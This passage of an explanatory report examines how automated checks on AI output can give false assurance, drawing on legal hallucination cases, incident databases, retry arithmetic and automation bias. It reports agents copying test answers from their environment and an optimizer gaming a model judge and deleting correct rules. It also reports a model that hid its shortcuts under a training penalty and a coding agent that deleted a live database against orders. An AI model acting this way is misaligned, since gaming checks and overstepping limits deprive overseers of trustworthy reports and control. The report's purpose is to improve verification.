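Invented addresses probably account for an even smaller share, since some of these links failed because of paywalls, blocked requests or slow servers. At least four fifths of Claude Opus 4.5's unsupported claims cited a page that loaded and covered the right subject.

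The court sample and the test aren't directly comparable. The tested models could search the web, so they were less likely to invent sources than a chatbot without search. Legal briefs also differ from research reports, and the test's judge counted uncertain cases as unsupported. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain why unsupported claims are common in the reports but misrepresentation never appears alone in the court sample. A more likely explanation is that courts mostly catch errors that are easy to prove.

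### Why incident lists favor errors that are easy to detect

The same problem affects general databases of AI incidents. The two best known are the AI Incident Database, which volunteers help to fill, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Both rely mainly on news articles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the first and 9,218 in the second.

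Mengesha and colleagues describe six conditions an incident must meet to enter such a database. The harm has to be detectable, somebody has to recognize that AI caused it, a record has to survive, and the record has to reach someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition. These chances multiply, so an incident with a 90% chance of meeting each condition gets in 53% of the time, and one with a 50% chance at each gets in less than 2% of the time.

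A shocking chatbot reply that spreads online is likely to be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a country where people don't speak English. The model penalizes residents of certain postcodes, but no single resident can afford to sue and no journalist writes about it. The company eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

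This bias can make code checks look much better than they are. In the example with 20 fake citations and 100 unsupported claims per 1,000 outputs, if people notice and report half of the fake citations but only 1% of the unsupported claims, the incident list contains ten fake citations and one unsupported claim. A check that catches 95% of fake citations and no unsupported claims would have caught 86% of the listed errors, but only 16% of all 120 errors. The two figures differ so much because fake citations are easy for both readers and programs to detect.

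Growth in a database is hard to interpret too. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put Charlotin's total at 712 decisions at the end of 2025. By 10 October 2026 it had reached 2,184, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, which points out that nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were never challenged. The number of recorded incidents is roughly

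recorded incidents = amount of use × harmful failures per use × share reported

The total could therefore triple because more people use AI, because it makes more mistakes, or because judges have started to look for them.

### What incident data by failure type can show

Some databases sort agent failures in more detail. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 public records and sorted them by how each event became public:

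| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that someone disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Real harm occurred in 184 of the 487 records (38%), but this isn't the rate at which agent failures cause harm, because it depends mostly on how many findings from researchers the registry includes. Among records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved real harm, rising to 31% when Kumar and colleagues left out the largest source.

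The registry can't supply catch rates either. For 390 of the records, the sources don't report how any safeguard performed, and the news rarely covers safeguards that worked. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that public databases lack the activity logs and system details needed to determine why an agent failed.

Sorting incidents by cause is difficult even when they are well described. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) sorted 1,331 incidents involving children by type of failure. Agreement between the people or programs assigning the types was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is below the usual threshold for firm conclusions. The study also allowed only one main failure per incident. If the refund agent overpaid a customer because it misread the booking and the monitor had no rule to stop the payment, this method would record only one of the two causes.

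Incident data is more useful for the first step of the procedure, listing the ways a system can fail. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a security test with 1,054 cases, all of which involve an attacker who plants instructions in a tool's response. A developer who used only InjecAgent would not test for the 92 failures in the registry that involved no attacker. In one of these, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database in July 2025 after its user had repeatedly told it not to make changes.

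To estimate how often each kind of failure happens, a company needs a complete log of its own agent's failures. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes one developer's log of 118 failures by coding agents, nearly all of them within six weeks. The largest group, 48 failures, involved out-of-date documentation, a problem newspapers wouldn't report. The developer responded to 38 of the 118 failures with code, such as a new automatic check, and to 23 with a written rule. For the other 57, the developer only corrected the document or record. Outdated documentation kept returning even after the developer added new checks, so a company shouldn't set a failure's catch rate to 100% in the formula just because it has added a check for it.

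## When passed checks give false assurance, and how to prevent it

Readers seldom know how a program checked an output. If they know only that it passed, they may trust it more than the checks justify. This can happen because the checks cover less than readers assume, because someone corrected only the errors a check can detect, because the system had many chances to pass, or because reviewers read less carefully once a program had checked the output.

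### Real citations in wrong answers

In 2023, companies began to advertise AI legal research tools as a way to prevent invented cases. These tools search a legal database and give the results to a model, which writes the answer. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a Stanford preprint, quotes three of the companies' claims. Casetext described the method as "eliminating" hallucinations, Thomson Reuters said it avoided them, and LexisNexis guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations.

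In the final version of their study, published in a legal journal, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested the tools on more than 200 questions and counted answers that were wrong or cited a source that didn't support them. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives the rates as 17% for Lexis+ AI, 33% for Westlaw's tool and 43% for GPT-4 on its own. LexisNexis's promise was about citations, and a tool can keep that promise while giving wrong answers, because a real case may not support the point it is cited for.

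*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a source must justify a claim for the right jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the case, and must still have legal force. A database lookup can confirm that a cited case exists, but not that it meets these requirements.

Even looking up a citation in a legal database can give false assurance. In 2023, a US judge who had sanctioned lawyers for citing invented cases attached one of the fakes to his opinion as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis added the full text of the fake case to their databases, with links to other fake cases. They removed it within a few days, but until then a lookup could have confirmed a case that didn't exist.

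The Stanford rates are old, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that they seem to describe earlier versions of the products. Magesh and colleagues also designed their questions to expose weaknesses, so the rates may be higher than in everyday use.

Later tests are more favorable, but they cover different tools. In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared three legal products and ChatGPT with lawyers on 200 questions about US law. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the four AI products scored within four points of one another. One of them, Alexi, scored 80% for accuracy, while the lawyers scored 71%, according to its maker's press release on Business Wire.

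Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems built for research. The best one combined keyword search with GPT-5. When it answered questions about the EU's data protection law, only 1.5% of its claims on average were unsupported or contradicted. But its answers contained about 18 claims each, and 20.1% of the answers included at least one such claim. A company that publishes only the first figure could easily give readers the wrong impression.

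Das and colleagues also found high error rates when questions written by legal experts contained a false assumption. A customer who has booked only a hotel makes such an assumption by asking about "my package."

In April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel for a brief that contained errors. Vaquill AI quotes the appeals court's remark that the risk of such errors remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

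### Corrections that remove only the evidence

If a text fails a check and someone removes only the fault that the program detected, the text may pass while the underlying mistake remains.

This happened in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon lawsuit over a family winery. Between January and May 2025, the plaintiffs filed three briefs that cited 15 nonexistent cases and contained eight fabricated quotations. After the other side objected, the plaintiffs' lawyer filed amended briefs. According to Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction*, the court found in its December 2025 order that the lawyer had deleted the fake cases and quotations but left the statements of law in place without a citation. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* quotes the judge's finding that the amended briefs "continue to contain misstatements of law".

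A citation lookup would have flagged the original briefs, but the amended briefs no longer contained those 15 citations. The judge called the changes an attempted cover-up and dismissed the plaintiffs' claims. Two lawyers had to pay a total of about $110,000.

A Delaware lawyer made an even smaller change after the other side pointed out false citations and quotations in a brief the lawyer had revised with AI. The lawyer filed a correction the next day, but it "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis", the judge wrote in a July court order, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026).

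For example, the corrected brief still cited a 2002 case for the idea that people who manage a company almost always have a financial stake aligned with the company's. The case is about using company money for personal benefit and doesn't mention that idea. A quotation checker looks for text inside quotation marks, so it had nothing to compare after the edit. A citation lookup would also pass the sentence, because the case is real.

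A wrapper can guard against this by recording both the failed citation and the claim that relied on it. If the claim reappears in the next draft without a new source, code can reject the draft. Exact or approximate matching won't find a claim that the model has thoroughly reworded, so a judge model or a person should compare the drafts too. An Oregon appeals court took a similar approach in *Doiban*, another case involving fabricated citations. According to Vaquill AI, the court allowed a replacement brief only if the lawyer also corrected the description of the five remaining cases.

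Training can have the same effect as a superficial correction. In Google's training run, a penalty made a model mention its shortcuts less often, but there was no sign that it took fewer shortcuts.

### Trying until something passes

Returning a rejected output to the model for another try fixes many mistakes, but it also gives wrong answers more chances to get through.

In this invented example, a wrapper handles 1,000 requests. The model answers 900 correctly at the first attempt and always gets the other 100 wrong. The check passes every correct answer, and each new wrong draft has a 10% chance of passing. The chance that a wrong draft passes within n attempts is

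1 − 0.9<sup>n</sup>

| Attempts allowed | Requests that end in a pass | Wrong answers released | Share of released answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 910 | 10 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 941 | 41 | 4.4% |
| 10 | 965 | 65 | 6.7% |
| 20 | 988 | 88 | 8.9% |

Someone who watched only the pass rate would see it rise from 91% to nearly 99% and miss that the share of released answers that are wrong had grown eightfold, even though the check is as accurate as before. The calculation assumes each draft has an independent chance of passing. If a model repeats the same wrong draft, code will reject it every time, but a model that is given the reason for each failure may get past the check sooner.

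The effect can be much stronger when a system changes itself to score higher on a test. Wahi describes a contract-analysis system that passed all 47 of its test cases because its agents had found the expected answers in their working environment and copied them. Without access to the answers, the same system passed only 32 cases (68.1%). Across six sets of tests, every run with access to the answers scored 100%, while runs without it scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

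A mistake in the test exposed the copying. The expected answer for one case treated a period in a standard preamble as a fatal compliance violation, and the agents reached the same conclusion, which no honest analysis would reach.

Scores can also rise without improvement in ways other than copying answers. In another test, a model judge favored certain terms when it rated how well an agent explained its findings. An optimizer added those terms to every explanation, and the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding faults in contracts. In a third case, a data error had marked a faulty contract as compliant, and the optimizer deleted correct tax rules from the agent's instructions so that the agent's answers would match the wrong label.

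Wahi's systems are private, and most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases, so the study can't show how common these failures are elsewhere.

### Reviewers who trust the check

People often accept a machine's answer even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it. Psychologists call this automation bias. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and others, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

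| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists saw a specific rating for each image, so a general label such as "verified" may influence people less.

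The Delaware brief shows that checks can also fail when people divide responsibility for them. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer who signed the brief led his firm's AI subcommittee. He gave the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the cases himself. The firm had a policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training. The judge ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 and did not penalize the firm.

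Adding a code check can leave more errors in the final output if it makes reviewers less careful. Suppose a batch of letters contains 100 errors and reviewers working alone catch 60% of them, so 40 remain. The company then adds a code check that catches 30 of the 100. If reviewers still catch 60% of the other 70, only 28 errors remain. But if they catch only 40%, 42 remain, two more than without the check. In this example, the check helps only if reviewers catch more than about 43% of the errors it misses.

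A company can measure how often reviewers catch errors in outputs that passed the checks by hiding a few known errors among them. It can also give reviewers evidence along with the verdict, which helped specialists who checked AI-written research reports.

### What cheap checks still do well

Despite these problems, removing the checks would usually make things worse. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that the lawyers in *Couvrette* did not verify their citations with a conventional citator. A lookup that takes seconds could have stopped 15 nonexistent cases from reaching the court. It would also have left a reviewer more time to read the real cases, a task that a lookup cannot do.

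Tests of whole systems support this. Code rules raised the airline agent's success rate, and checks on the enforceable requirements ended violations without reducing the share of tasks completed. The legal research tools made fewer mistakes than GPT-4 alone, though probably more because they searched a database than because their answers were checked.

Wahi's study gives some idea of how often checks help. Over roughly 50 rounds, fixed checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. A model judge had approved six of these, but they lowered the test score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Two others broke a limit on the number of examples, though the optimizer's instructions would have allowed them. Developers can avoid such pointless rejections by giving the optimizer the same rules that the check enforces.

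Checks on the text of a change also use very few tokens. In one run with 100 test cases, proposing and grading a change took about 15,000 tokens, while rerunning the tests took about 45 million. It therefore makes sense to run the simplest checks first, so that token-heavy tests and human reviewers deal only with what passes.

### Combining code, judges and people

The following rules combine the verdicts of a code check and a model judge:

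| Code check | Model judge | What the wrapper does |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | Any verdict | Blocks the output or returns it for another try |
| Unresolved | Any verdict | Sends it to a person |
| Verified | Rejects or is unsure | Returns it for another try or sends it to a person |
| Verified | Approves | Releases it, and sends a random sample for full review |

The judge can never overrule a rejection by code, because if it could, persuasive text could get past every check. If a rule is wrong, as the airline agent's baggage rule usually was, a person should correct it.

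Passing a code check doesn't cancel a judge's objection, because the code and the judge usually check different properties. The company should measure how often the judge wrongly accepts or rejects outputs on human-labeled examples.

The wrapper should also limit the number of attempts, record how many each output needed, and send the request to a person when the limit is reached. Wahi's system allows three attempts, but Wahi warns that a change accepted on the third may be better or may only suit that judge better.

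People who handle the unresolved cases need enough time to review each one properly. Amer and colleagues argue that a human approval step alone isn't responsible oversight. Reviewers need the information to question a result and the authority to change the rules or suspend the system. A company that expects someone to clear hundreds of doubtful cases an hour will probably get approvals without much review.

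### Finding out what the checks missed

Developers should keep some test cases away from anyone, or any model, that is trying to improve the system. Wahi used 81 of 100 cases for improvement and held back the other 19. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the cases used for improvement and 10.5 on those held back, which suggests the improvement was real. Smaller sets had only four to eight held-back cases, so a single case could change the score by 12 to 25 points.

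Wahi also recommends planting test cases that no honest system can pass, like the one with the period. A perfect score is then a sign that the system has seen the answers. A system could avoid detection by failing those cases on purpose, but Wahi hasn't observed this.

Test cases can't show how the checks perform on real work, so people also need to review a random sample of outputs that passed. Suppose the travel company's agent writes 2,000 letters in a month. The checks reject 100, of which 90 are really bad. Reviewers then read 200 of the 1,900 letters that passed and find four bad ones:

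- **Bad letters that passed:** 4 ÷ 200 = 2%, or about 38 of the 1,900
- **All bad letters:** 90 + 38 = 128
- **Miss rate:** 38 ÷ 128 = 30%

Four is a small number, so the estimate is rough. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 10% to 52%. A larger sample would narrow the interval, and the company can get one by combining several months of data if the agent and the checks stay the same.

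The company should publish the miss rate, the sample size and what counted as an error. Buyers rarely get this information, and the results they do see may be only the favorable ones. At least one major vendor took part in the Vals AI test and then asked to keep its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025).

### A pass notice for the refund letter

Amer and colleagues say that anyone who proposes a system should state exactly what they are assuring, and should distinguish proven guarantees from measured reliability and untested expectations. The same advice applies to a notice on a single letter.

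Suppose the travel company runs three code checks on the agent's original refund letter. They test the arithmetic, the citation with its quotation, and the payment limit. The letter passes all three, so a label reading "Calculation, legal source and payment verified" might seem fair. Most readers would take it to mean that the refund is correct. A more accurate notice would read:

> Automated checks confirmed that the refund of £300.90 follows from the figures in this letter, that regulation 14 exists and contains the quoted words, and that the payment is within the £500 limit. They did not cover whether the customer booked three nights, whether regulation 14 applies to this booking, whether the agent searched for earlier refunds, or whether the payee account is correct. Last month, reviewers found errors in 4 of 200 letters that had passed these checks.

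An employee who reads this notice knows to open the booking record before sending the letter, and will find that the customer booked two nights. If many letters need the same manual step, the company should automate it. If the code compared this letter with the booking record, the agent's log and the original payment card, the letter would fail all three checks.
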